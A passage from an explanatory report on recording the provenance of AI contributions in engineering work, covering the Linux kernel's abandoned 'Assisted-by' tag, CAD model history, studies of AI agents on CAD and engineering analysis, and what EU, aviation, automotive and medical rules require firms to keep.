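
Levin had promised to write the rule down but not to enforce it, and the project was slow to support the new tag. In March 2026 Bart Van Assche pointed out that the kernel's own patch-checking script flagged it.

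On 1 July a maintainer, Christian Brauner, proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, objected that the kernel's history had started to work like free advertising for AI companies, and couldn't see what anyone would do with the details. Brauner would have preferred to drop disclosure altogether, saying that most people outside the core contributors ignored the rule, but accepted that reviewers would still know to take care if they saw only "LLM".

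Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, replied that he recalled two reasons for recording the model. If a court ruled against a particular model over copyright, the developers could find the commits it might have tainted. They could do the same if a model turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw. Corbet would not predict whether either use would prove worthwhile.

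The next day Jeff Layton posted a rival patch to delete the requirement. Layton argued that many people did not follow it, that it advertised proprietary products, and that nobody had a clear purpose for the data. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, asked the others not to delete it. Kroah-Hartman thought the model's name didn't matter and contributors could make one up, but the tag was already useful for signalling that a patch needed a different kind of review. Kroah-Hartman added that anyone who lied about it would be responsible for the lie. Corbet thought that many contributors had never read the rule. Laurent Pinchart, another developer, noted that contributors would still be asked for disclosure under a separate kernel document on generated content if the tag were removed.

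Others wanted to know what the model had done, regardless of which model it was. David Hildenbrand suggested describing this in a comment on the tag, and his examples ranged from translating the commit message to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Theodore Ts'o, as quoted by Mauro Carvalho Chehab, argued against requiring model names because some developers use unreleased models whose names are not public. In another exchange, one developer proposed putting the information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, because it has room for nuance, but another found a standard tag much clearer.

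Corbet posted a tidied version of Brauner's patch on 22 July. Layton was among its reviewers, despite having proposed to remove the tag entirely. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* was still nervous about applying the patch without a clear consensus, and mentioned that at least one maintainer was stripping "Assisted-by" tags out of patches before accepting them. A maintainer could therefore remove a contributor's disclosure before the patch enters the commit history, and later readers of the commit would not know it had existed.

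In September Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads the project, half-jokingly blamed AI for an unusually large test release. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, remarked that the kernel already had a tag for disclosing AI use that could settle the question, but developers used it too rarely for it to settle much. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports a count by the news site LWN, which found the tag on 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in that development cycle, or about 10 per cent. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90 per cent of contributors were using language models.

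About thirty developers met in Prague on 8 October for the 2026 summit and agreed to drop the tag. Corbet told them they should either enforce the rule or abandon it. Torvalds thought that many people were ashamed to admit using AI and that a compulsory tag might scare them away from using it. Shuah Khan still found the tag useful. Thomas Gleixner suggested, half in jest, a "Not-assisted-by" tag for patches written without AI. Levin, who had written the policy, posted the patch to remove the tag the next day, and Kroah-Hartman now supported the removal, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026).

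Pinchart still argued that the project should set expectations even if some people ignored them. Torvalds replied that Pinchart should then give up compilers and write in assembler, the low-level language that compilers produce. The underlying point was that contributors have to understand what they submit, whatever tools they used.

The removal had not been merged by 16 October, but by early November the published policy, Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, no longer had an attribution section or mentioned "Assisted-by". The policy still bans AI sign-offs, requires the human submitter to take full responsibility, and refers contributors to the guidelines on generated content, which Levin's patch did not change. The kernel no longer asks for disclosure in the permanent history, but it has not abolished disclosure. The summit suggested putting it in the cover letter.

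### Does an auditor need the model's name?

Those who wanted the model's name removed can say that the signature already provides the important safeguard, because the signer has to fix a bad patch even if a model wrote it. Reviewers need to judge the code itself, and knowing which version of a model wrote it helps them little. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that the developers have also secured a budget for Meta's models to review patches, and that they run several models on each patch to filter out false reports of problems.

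A signature identifies one person and one patch, so it is less helpful when somebody finds a fault and wants to know where else it occurs. If a model version tended to leave out a safety check, searching the commit history for its name would list every tagged commit to recheck, whereas the signers might not remember which model they had used months earlier. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, slightly overstates the problem when it complains that nobody will now be able to tell readily whether AI-generated code introduced a given defect. Mailing-list archives preserve cover letters, and some commits contain the identifier of the email they came from. But an investigator would have to follow those links one commit at a time and read the free text in each email.

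The kernel's developers were probably right about the tag as people actually used it. If most AI-assisted patches lacked it, a search for a faulty model's patches would have missed most of them, and a missing tag would not have shown that a patch was written without AI. Brauner's compromise would have removed even this limited use, because the label "LLM" warns a reviewer but doesn't let a later auditor search for a particular model. The problem was that the record depended on contributors remembering the rule and being willing to admit to AI use when they thought others would hold it against them.

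An engineering firm can record the model version automatically by installing Git AI or a similar tool on every laptop. The kernel's maintainers can't do this on the machines of thousands of outside contributors, but the bracket's designers all work for one employer. Keeping the version then takes almost no effort, and both of Corbet's reasons for wanting it fully apply.

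## Can CAD models and requirements be tracked in the same way?

One of the bracket's three AI contributions is code. The other two are requirement R-12 and the CAD model. Requirements are text, so much of what works for code also works for them. Geometry is harder to track because nobody writes a shape line by line.

### How CAD software stores a part

Most mechanical CAD programs build a part from a sequence of operations, known as the feature history. For the bracket, the designer might draw an L-shaped outline with walls 5 mm thick (a sketch), stretch it into a solid (an extrusion), round the inside corner (a fillet) and cut four bolt holes, two in each arm of the L. The designer can later change the dimensions of any operation, and the program then reruns the sequence to rebuild the part.

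The rebuilt part is a boundary representation (B-rep), a set of surfaces that enclose the solid. The bracket's B-rep has thirteen faces: eight from the L-shaped solid, one from the fillet and four from the holes. A native file from a program such as SOLIDWORKS contains both the history and the B-rep, but engineers often exchange models in STEP, a standard format that most CAD programs can read. A STEP export normally keeps the B-rep, the units and perhaps the names and colours of parts. It usually drops the sketches, the order of the operations, the editable dimensions and any formulas that connect them.

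A customer who opens the bracket as a STEP file can therefore measure the wall, but can't tell whether a person typed in "5" or a formula derived it from the load in R-12. The customer can't work this out from the shape either, because a B-rep does not uniquely determine the feature history, as *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (Zou, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out. The finished bracket would look the same whether the designer joined two plates or cut a corner out of a solid block.

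### Why a face has no single author

Suppose the firm corrects R-12 to 5.4 kN, so the bracket has to bear 8.1 kN instead of 6.75. If bending limits its strength, the load it can bear grows with the square of the wall thickness. The new wall is then

5 mm × √(8.1 ÷ 6.75) ≈ 5.5 mm

An engineer changes one number in the sketch and the program rebuilds the part. If the outside dimensions stay the same, eleven of the thirteen faces change, all except the two outer ones. The two inner faces and the fillet move, the two ends and two sides get new outlines, and all four holes get deeper.

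If an AI agent had built the original model, it would be hard to say who made those eleven faces, because the agent would have chosen their general shape and the engineer would have chosen one dimension that affects them all. A line of code normally has one most recent author, whom `git blame` can find. In a CAD model, people and agents write operations and dimensions, each of which can affect many faces that other operations also shaped.

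Face numbers don't reliably identify surfaces either. CAD programs number a part's faces and edges when they build it, and if somebody adds or deletes an early operation, face 7 may become a different surface. Engineers call this the topological naming problem and know it mainly as a nuisance, because a fillet can move to the wrong edge or fail. CAD programs try to match the old faces with the new ones, with mixed success. A record that credits an AI system with "face 7" could therefore refer to the wrong surface after the next rebuild. The line numbers in the bracket's control code shifted similarly, but Git could recover the original number.

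### File, feature or script

The whole file is the easiest unit to record, because a firm can hash it and attach a provenance record whatever CAD program it uses. Like a commit trailer, though, this record doesn't distinguish the agent's work from the engineer's within the file. The hash can also change when the design hasn't. For example, the header of a STEP file includes the time of export, so two exports of an unchanged bracket have different hashes, and only comparing the geometry would show that they match.

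A record for each feature is closer to what an investigator wants to know. The firm could name the wall thickness in the model and note beside it who set it to 5 mm, in which session, and based on which requirement. But these notes depend on one vendor's software, and a STEP export will probably lose them along with the rest of the history.

An agent often builds a model by writing a script that instructs the CAD software. The firm can keep the script in Git and track it line by line like the control code, so a line such as `wall = 5.0` has a recorded author, date and session. Unlike the AI session, the script can be rerun and should give the same shape, provided that the firm has kept the same version of the CAD software. However, if an engineer later opens the model and moves a hole by hand, the script no longer describes the part.

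If a script generates the CAD model, the script is the best unit to track, but the firm should store the script's hash with the hash of the file it produced. A mismatch would show that someone had changed one without the other. For parts that engineers edit by hand, named dimensions are the next best unit.

### GPT-6 Astra on 55 CAD tasks

The format an AI system delivers partly determines how much of this history it leaves behind. In October 2026, Zou and colleagues at Zhejiang University published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on six kinds of CAD work. The model ran at its highest reasoning setting, could write and run code, and started a new conversation for each case. In the table, a "valid" solid is one whose surfaces enclose it properly, without defects such as surfaces that cut through themselves.

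| Task | Cases | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a part | 12 | Name of the class | 12 correct |
| Recognise machined features | 6 | List of features | 3 fully correct |
| Build from engineering drawings | 8 | STEP | All parts valid in 6; 1 of 3 multi-part sets fitted together |
| Build from a text description | 12 | STEP | 12 met every listed requirement; 11 valid |
| Build from rendered images | 6 | STEP | 6 valid, with errors in scale and local shape |
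| Rebuild an editable model from a STEP file | 11 | SOLIDWORKS | 6 valid; 4 of these passed all ten test edits |

In 26 of the 55 cases, the final product was a STEP file. A firm that kept only that file would have the shape but not the operations that made it. The eleven SOLIDWORKS files have a feature history, but GPT-6 Astra inferred it from the finished shape. An engineer who opened one of these files years later could easily mistake the history for the original designer's sequence. The provenance record should therefore state that the history is a reconstruction and identify the STEP file it came from.

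An inferred history can produce the right shape but fail when someone edits the model. One rebuilt housing matched the original surfaces to within about 0.06 mm on average, yet six of its ten test edits failed. When the testers increased the depth of one section from 36 to 54 mm, the new material closed a hole. On another part, they halved the diameter of a flange, and the bolt holes disappeared because their positions were now outside the metal. These are large changes, and the testers edited only the rebuilt models, so the results don't show how often the same edits would fail on an engineer's own model. Overall, 52 of 60 edits passed on the six valid models.

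Two of the drawing cases resemble the invented bracket. GPT-6 Astra modelled a general-purpose bracket correctly except for two small holes, which it omitted. When the testers removed most of the dimensions from the drawing, the model included the holes. One pair of runs can't establish that fewer dimensions help, but the difference is a reason for the record to identify the exact version of the drawing that the model received. In a set of engine drawings, a numeral 6 appeared upside down, and the model made a bolt-like head 9 mm thick instead of 6 mm. This error is much like the swapped digits in R-12, and a test for valid solids would not catch it, because a head of the wrong thickness is still a valid solid.

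GPT-6 Astra also checked and revised its own work, averaging four iterations on the text tasks. This often helped. One engine block went from meeting 8.3 per cent of its listed requirements to meeting all of them after the model corrected cooling passages that opened into the wrong cavity. But some repairs increased the error. The average surface error on a forked shaft rose from 4.47 to 5.05 mm before falling to 0.53 mm. On a different engine block, with web search switched off, it rose from 2.61 to 5.91 mm before falling to 1.62 mm. Neither of the two solids was valid at the end. According to Zou and colleagues, the model does not reliably predict which other parts of the geometry a change will affect.

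A design could also score higher and still have a fault. The model raised the share of requirements that a robotic gripper met from 41.7 to 100 per cent, but the design had nothing to fasten the drive gear to the motor shaft, so the motor would not reliably turn the gear. The requirements did not cover that connection.

### What to keep for each revision

If the firm keeps only the final model, an investigator can't tell whether a defect was there from the start or came in with a repair. For the change to the bracket's wall, a sufficient record might look like this:

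| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Starting point | Revision 3, with the hashes of its script and native file |
| Change | Wall thickness from 5.0 to 5.5 mm |
| Reason | R-12 revision B; old wall too weak for 8.1 kN |
| Made by | Agent, model version, session and supervising engineer |
| Software | CAD program and version |
| New files | Hashes of the script, native file and STEP export |
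| Effects | Eleven faces changed; hole positions unchanged |
| Checks | Valid solid, clearances and strength, each with its limit and result |
| Approval | Name and date |

The firm should repeat every check after each revision, because fixing one problem may break something that worked before. It should also keep the rejected revisions. This takes little effort. In the Zhejiang text tasks, one sentence in the prompt told the model to save its work after every iteration.

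### DUCTILE: an agent for engineering analysis

AI agents have also begun to run calculations like the strength check in that table. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) describes an agent for engineering analysis and its trial at GKN Aerospace, which makes jet engine parts and employs the first author. The language model reads the company's written procedure, inspects the input files and writes scripts to connect the tools, while verified engineering software does the calculations.

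The design follows twelve requirements, several of which concern records. The firm must fix and log the inputs and the versions of the model, prompt and tools. Each artifact must link to the step that produced it, including the command, its printed output, a checksum and the time. Engineers and auditors must be able to inspect everything, with no hidden state. If the model, prompts, tools or written procedure change, the evaluation must be repeated before further use. Since a language model may not give the same output twice, Pradas-Gómez and colleagues ask that runs be reproducible or, failing that, that the log allow someone to trace a result to its cause.

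They built the agent on Claude Code and gave it a strength analysis of the structure at the rear of a jet engine's turbine. The shape of the part had not changed, but the engine manufacturer had sent new loads, and the task differed from the previous analysis in four ways. The load file was in another format, and the names of the connection points used "right" and "left" instead of "starboard" and "port". Either change would have stopped an ordinary script. The forces were also in imperial units, and a separate instruction said to multiply those in one direction by 1.04. These two changes were more dangerous because they would have produced wrong numbers without any error message.

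Two engineers at the company tried the agent. One approved its plan and checked the results at the end. The other, who had not worked with agents before, went one step at a time and inspected each output. Both got the same correct files. The researchers then ran the task ten more times without changing anything, and the agent handled all four differences every time. They evaluated the runs with a numerical comparison and with Claude Opus 4.6, the same model that powers the agent. A human expert reviewed the model's verdicts and agreed with all of them.

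Ten successes in a row are weaker evidence than they may seem. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* each time, the chance of ten successes is *p*¹⁰. The smallest value of *p* that would still produce such a run one time in twenty is

0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74

The trial's ten consecutive successes support a success rate of at least 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues report that supporting a rate of 90 per cent would take 29 consecutive successes, and 99 per cent would take 299. They consider ten enough to begin using an agent because an engineer still reviews each result. All ten runs used the same input files, so they provide no evidence about a fifth kind of surprise. The study did not cover CAD geometry.

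The records are useful whatever the true success rate is. The agent's scripts are stored with the inputs and outputs, so an auditor can open one and see whether it applied the factor of 1.04. A script for the bracket would contain the load of 4.5 kN and a reference to R-12, which the auditor would still have to trace to its source.

### From R-12 to a sentence in the load document

The PROV record in the earlier example leads from R-12 to issue 3 of the customer's load document, which could be hundreds of pages long. *ReqGenX* (Ayon, Fahmi and colleagues, 2026) describes a research pipeline with finer links. The pipeline starts from a finished software specification and generates the kinds of notes that analysts normally write before the specification, such as use cases and lists of constraints.

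ReqGenX splits the specification into sections and stores the text of each as a "chunk". A language model breaks each chunk into "atoms", single statements that make sense on their own. In one example, a section states that a product uses the Qt graphics library and must run on every operating system that Qt supports. ReqGenX turns this into two atoms, which go into different notes. A second model reviews the atoms and sends poor ones back for revision. Three models then vote on a tag for each atom, such as "scope" or "requirement", and a person settles unresolved cases. The tag determines what type of note the pipeline writes. Each section, chunk, atom, tag and note has an identifier, and the pipeline stores the links between them.

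Suppose the AI session that wrote R-12 had kept links like these:

| Link | Entry for R-12 |
|---|---|
| Requirement | R-12: the bracket shall carry a load of 4.5 kN |
| Tag | Requirement |
| Atom | No. 7: the greatest load on the bracket in service is 5.4 kN |
| Chunk | Text of section 4.2, "Service loads" |
| Source | Customer's load document, issue 3, with its content hash |

In the table, an investigator finds 4.5 in the requirement and 5.4 in the atom, so in this scenario the digits were swapped during drafting. A model also wrote the atom, so the investigator still has to open section 4.2 and find the original sentence with the 5.4 kN figure. ReqGenX's source links identify only the section. That is precise enough for a section of ten lines, but for longer sections it would be worth storing the sentence's position too.

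Ayon and colleagues tested the pipeline on seven specifications totalling 1,408 sentences. An automatic score of how well the source supports an atom (maximum 1) typically had a median between 0.96 and 0.99. Coverage of the source varied much more, from 35.6 to 93.5 per cent. The models' extractions were mostly faithful, but they sometimes left out a great deal. Backward links can't reveal these omissions, because a statement that never became an atom has no link to follow. An auditor therefore also needs a list of the source sentences that produced no atoms.

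A general score for meaning may also miss two swapped digits, since the rest of the sentence is right. A simple program that checks whether each number in a requirement occurs in its source would be a better safeguard and would have flagged R-12.

Ayon and colleagues state that their metadata is not a complete industrial traceability solution, and they present ReqGenX as a way to study language models, not as a finished tool. They also excluded specifications with substantial figures or tables because these have no fixed reading order. This is a serious gap for mechanical engineering, where a customer may well specify loads in a table.

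### Labels for origin and checking

A firm that stores thousands of such statements needs to see quickly which ones came from a model and which ones somebody has checked. *Handling AI-generated knowledge artifacts in generative product engineering* (Becker, Mollahassani and colleagues, 2026), published by the Design Society, proposes a classification for this. It uses "artifact" more broadly than most engineers would. Primary artifacts are individual pieces of knowledge, such as a battery and its properties. Secondary artifacts include the prompts, source references and logs behind them, and tertiary artifacts are finished products such as system models, code and chats.

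Each primary artifact has one of four labels, showing whether an AI system or a person made it and whether it has passed an automatic check. An AI contribution starts as AIN0 and a human one as HN0. The check compares the item with the project's agreed vocabulary and with rules about data types and required properties. Items that pass become AIN1 or HN1. Engineers then accept, postpone or reject each item, and the AI system may use only accepted ones when it answers questions or proposes designs. Rejected items stay on file so that the system doesn't keep suggesting them.

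Becker and colleagues demonstrate this by adapting an ordinary bicycle's documentation for an electric one. New requirements included a legal limit of 25 km/h for motor assistance and a mass below 25 kg. The battery, which the AI system had extracted from documents, matched the vocabulary and became AIN1. A speed regulator that an engineer had added had no match, so it remained HN0, and the reviewers rejected it. The label therefore reflects an item's origin, not its quality. The demonstration is a worked example without measurements, so the paper's claim that the method reduces duplicated work is untested.

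R-12 would probably have become AIN1, since "4.5 kN" is a number with the right unit in the right place. The label could still have helped if the firm had adopted one of the paper's sample policies, which lets only checked human items influence safety-related designs. An engineer would then have had to enter the load themselves, ideally from the customer's document. But the policy also tempts engineers to retype the AI system's figure and label it as human, because that is the quickest way to comply.

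### When may AI output enter the design?

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) proposes more precise rules for safety-critical work. Tan, an engineer at Queen's University Belfast, divides a project into units of work and specifies whether and how AI may be used in each. An AI system may produce an artifact if engineers can use a fixed computer check to accept or reject it. If no such check is available but the task recurs often, they can use a statistical test calibrated on past cases. Otherwise, an authorised person must approve the AI output or use it only as advice. For the remaining units, an established tool or a person does the work without AI.

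The fixed check gives the firmest guarantee, but a limited one. If the check works properly, then

artifact admitted → artifact satisfies the written criteria

The criteria may still not express what the customer needs. A check on the bracket's CAD model would start from R-12, as the audits did, and miss the error. In Tan's view, approving a set of criteria records somebody's decision but does not prove the criteria right.

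Tan tried the framework on a 2.4-metre section of an aircraft wing's main beam. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a CAD script in about 40 seconds. A checking program ran the script, imported the resulting STEP file and made 23 checks, all of which the script passed at the first attempt. Before the study, Tan had tested the checking program on 15 deliberately altered designs, and it rejected every one. One had a hole 1 mm out of place, and in another the script printed the correct overall dimensions even though a hole had moved. The program also accepted a script that built the correct shape by a different sequence of operations. Because it examines only the finished shape, it would not catch the faulty dependencies that Zou and colleagues found when they edited their models.

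The stored record for the script includes the hashes of the prompt and script, and the requested model. It has two gaps that Tan could not close, because Anthropic's interface did not return the identifier of the model that actually ran and provided no way to enforce the plan's "High" reasoning setting.

Before the run, Tan also hashed the acceptance criteria and tools so that nobody could relax a limit later without being noticed. The stress used for the criterion was 246.5 megapascals, well below the limit of 469, but it changed by 25.9 per cent when the calculation used a finer mesh, and the rules set beforehand allowed a change of only 5 per cent. Tan therefore withheld a pass and recorded the question as one for engineering judgement.

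R-12 would fall under human acceptance, for which Tan requires the approver's name and authority, the AI system's part in the work, the reasons for the decision and the evidence consulted. The engineer who approved R-12 because 4.5 kN seemed reasonable would have had to name that evidence. This might have led the engineer to check the load document. If it didn't, the entry would at least show later that nobody had opened the document.

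Few existing records are likely to meet this standard. Tan applied the framework to the notes from an earlier run of the same wing analysis, made in April 2026, and found that none of the 22 items had all the required evidence. On the surviving evidence, some checks that the notes presented as formal or statistical verification were human judgements that no one had recorded. These gaps do not mean that the engineering was wrong. Tan led the study, approved its criteria and reviewed its results, so an independent auditor might have judged the later run more harshly.

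## What do laws and certification rules require to be recorded?

Tan's framework is voluntary. What a firm must record depends mainly on what the bracket is used in, because factory machines, aircraft, cars and medical devices each have their own rules. None of the main rules would require the firm to keep the model, prompt and source data behind R-12 together, though several require part of that record. The table shows what each would require the firm to keep if it applied.

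| Rule | Model | Prompt | Source data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Probably the name | No | Origin of training data |
| DO-178C, aircraft software | Probably name and version | No | Links to requirements |
| ISO 26262, car electronics | Name, version and configuration | Perhaps standing instructions | Links to requirements |
| FDA rules, medical devices | Perhaps, as validated software | No | Design inputs |
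| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Only if it is part of the product | No | No |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Whatever the firm has kept | Whatever the firm has kept | Whatever the firm has kept |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires logs and technical documentation only for "high-risk" AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment. For AI in products, the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives two conditions. The AI system must be a safety component of a product that EU safety law covers, or be such a product itself. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it against the safety rules.

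The model that designed the bracket does not meet the first condition. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a safety component as part of the regulated product, and GPT-6 Sol is not part of the machine. The Act's definition also begins with "a component of a product". Someone could still argue that the model qualifies, because the definition includes components whose failure endangers people, and a design tool that swaps two digits can do that. The draft doesn't discuss design tools, but its examples of safety components all work while the product is in use, such as a camera system that stops a robot when somebody walks into its cell.

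The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also removed machinery from the products to which the Act's record duties apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

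Suppose the machine contained an AI system that monitored the load on the bracket and stopped the machine before an overload. That system could well be high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. The log would show what the system did when the alarm sounded, but it would not explain the bracket's design or where the system's load limit came from. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs are insufficient even for high-risk work, because many failures come from how people delegate to an AI system and oversee it.

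The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires technical documentation that describes how the provider developed the system, step by step, including any third-party tools and how the provider used them. The documentation must also include the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the training data, and signed and dated test reports. If an engineer wrote a monitoring system's code with GPT-6 Sol, the provider should arguably mention the model in this documentation. One paragraph for the whole project might be enough, since the annex doesn't require a record of individual prompts or of which lines the model wrote.

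OpenAI has a separate duty as the maker of a general-purpose model. Since 2 August 2025, *Article 53* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) has required such companies to document a model's training, testing and evaluation results and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. The documentation would describe GPT-6 Sol in general and would not cover the session of 23 September.

The Act's closest rule to a provenance requirement is the one on marking synthetic content. Since 2 August 2026, providers of new generative systems have had to mark their output in a machine-readable way. A voluntary EU code suggests adding origin data where feasible, which PLMJ, a Portuguese law firm, lists as the system, provider, time, model version and type of operation. These fields make up most of the short record an investigator would want, but they don't include the prompt.

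But the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the rule does not cover source code, or outputs that stay inside a closed product-development process unless they are the final output. This excludes the bracket's control code and probably R-12. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI Generated Content* lists the absence of any risk of deception among the reasons for such exclusions. That makes sense for a rule meant to stop people mistaking synthetic content for real content, but the rule does not help engineers.

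### Aircraft

Developers of aircraft software usually follow DO-178C, guidance that the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. It assigns software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. DO-178C would apply to the bracket's control code but not to the metal part.

DO-178C requires configuration management, including baselines and change control. It also requires an index of the development environment, including the tools and their versions, so that somebody can rebuild or modify the software years later. An AI coding agent is a development tool, so the firm should probably list it. A compiler's version and settings largely determine its output, but a hosted model's name and version do not, and the index has no place for the prompt.

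A stricter rule applies when a tool replaces or automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output as the guidance otherwise demands. The firm must then qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that it works reliably. A companion document, DO-330, describes how. Tan notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration recognises this process and that the level of qualification depends on the tool's potential impact and the level of the software. Of the five qualification levels, a tool that could insert an error into Level A software needs the strictest, while one that could only fail to detect an error often needs the mildest.

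A hosted language model is a poor candidate for qualification. The firm would have to specify what the tool does and test a fixed version against that specification. DO-178C's 1992 predecessor allowed firms to qualify only deterministic tools, which give the same output for the same input in the same environment. Language models often do not. It is more practical to leave the model unqualified and verify its code as if a person had written it. Once engineers have reviewed the code against its requirements and tested it, certification doesn't depend on who or what wrote the first draft.

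ARP4754B, SAE's guideline for developing aircraft systems, asks developers to validate the requirements themselves (check that they are correct and complete) and to trace them to their sources. A reviewer who did this for R-12 would have found the swapped digits.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is preparing rules on AI itself. Its plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, links the rules to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The first proposal, from November 2025, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and is limited to supervised and unsupervised machine learning. The news site Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA intends to add generative AI later. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the framework to the rules for each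 area of aviation.

In a 2026 paper, EASA explains that AI is harder to assure than ordinary software because requirements may not fully describe its behaviour, and it may be sensitive to changes in data or to model updates. The same difficulties arise when a firm uses a model as a design tool, but the firm can already address them under DO-178C by verifying the model's output.

### Cars

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, applies similar reasoning to software tools. For each use of a tool, the firm answers two questions. Could a fault in the tool introduce an error into a safety-related item, or fail to detect one? If so, the tool impact is TI2, and otherwise TI1. How confident is the firm that it would prevent or detect such an error? High confidence is TD1, medium is TD2 and anything lower is TD3. Together the answers give a tool confidence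 level (TCL):

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification, but at the other two levels the firm has to qualify it, for example by testing it or showing a good record of past use.

The same model can be classified differently for different tasks. When an agent writes the control code from R-12, reviews and tests would probably catch a coding error, so the firm could justify TD1. When a model writes R-12 from the customer's document, the only check in the invented example is an engineer's judgment that the number is reasonable. That is closer to TD3, and the firm would need evidence that the model copies figures correctly. A firm that classified the model only once, as a "coding assistant", would miss this difference.

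ISO 26262 also requires the firm to document the tool's version, configuration and intended uses. "Configuration" could reasonably include the standing instructions, so this standard comes closest of these to covering the behavioural configuration. But the document describes planned use and doesn't record individual sessions. A qualification based on past use is valid only for the version that the firm used, so a name like chat-latest, which can refer to different versions over time, is unsuitable.

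### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) long required device makers to keep a "design history file" for each type of device. Since 2 February 2026, its rules have instead incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management, which requires a similar design and development file. This file must contain or refer to records of design changes and records showing that the design meets its requirements. The firm must keep its records for at least the device's lifetime and no less than two years after release.

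If the bracket held up part of a hospital bed, the file would include R-12, the reviews, the drawings and the load test. It would include the AI session only if the firm treated it as evidence that the design meets its requirements. ISO 13485 also requires firms to validate the software they use in their quality system, in proportion to the risk. That could cover a model that drafts controlled documents, but validating the model in general would not produce a record of what it did on a particular day.

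The FDA's 1997 rules on electronic records, known as Part 11, require a secure, time-stamped audit trail of operator entries and actions that create, change or delete records. Changes may not hide earlier information. A signed record must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as approval or authorship. For R-12, the trail would show which account entered "4.5 kN" and whether anybody changed it later. However, the trail begins when the requirement enters the controlled system, and in the example the digits were already wrong by then. If an agent worked through the engineer's account, the trail would record the engineer's name.

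Some developers are building more detailed records into tools for regulated firms. *Agile V* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) describes AI agents that write requirements, code, tests and audit documents, while people approve the scope and the release. A settings file records which model provider the team used in each development cycle. In a trial on a test system of about 500 lines, the entries were Gemini 1.5 Pro for the first cycle and Claude Opus 4.6 for the second. Each entry takes almost no effort to keep, but it covers a whole cycle rather than a single requirement.

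### Software components and product liability

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, with exceptions for sectors such as medical devices and aviation. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to draw up a software bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of a product's components. The list must include at least the product's top-level dependencies. Manufacturers do not have to publish it, but market authorities can ask for it.

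The list is meant to let a manufacturer find its affected products when somebody discovers a flaw in a shared component. If an AI agent adds an open-source library to the control code, the library goes on the list, but if the agent writes the same function itself, there is no component to list, even if its code has a flaw that it has also written into a hundred other products. The list would therefore not reveal a weakness common to one model's code.

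The revised Product Liability Directive, by contrast, concerns what happens after an injury. It applies to products, including software, that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The claim does not depend on whether a person or a model made the mistake.

If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

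This does not oblige a firm to create transcripts or keep them forever. If Claude Code deleted a session on its usual schedule, the firm cannot disclose it and has probably not broken the rule. But the firm may still need the transcript as evidence. In technically complex cases, a court may presume a defect or its link to the injury if the claimant shows that it is likely but would have excessive difficulty proving it, and the firm would then have to rebut the presumption.

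A supplier also has a defence if instructions from the maker of the finished product caused the defect. Suppose the bracket breaks and injures an operator. Its designers might avoid liability if the customer's load document had given 4.5 kN, but in the example it gave 5.4 kN, so the defence fails. Either way, the firm needs to know which issue of the document the model received. Claims can arise up to ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear, and by then nobody is likely to remember which issue was used.

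Keeping records also creates legal risk. The claimant could obtain a transcript, which might show that the engineer ignored a possible problem with the load that the model had flagged. The directive therefore gives firms a reason to keep source documents and approvals, but reasons both for and against keeping whole conversations.

### Should the rules ask how a draft was made?

The certification rules all require the firm to show that the artifact meets its requirements. If the firm wants to rely on a tool's output without checking it, it must also show that the tool can be trusted. For certification, a draft that someone will check in full doesn't need a record of how it was made.

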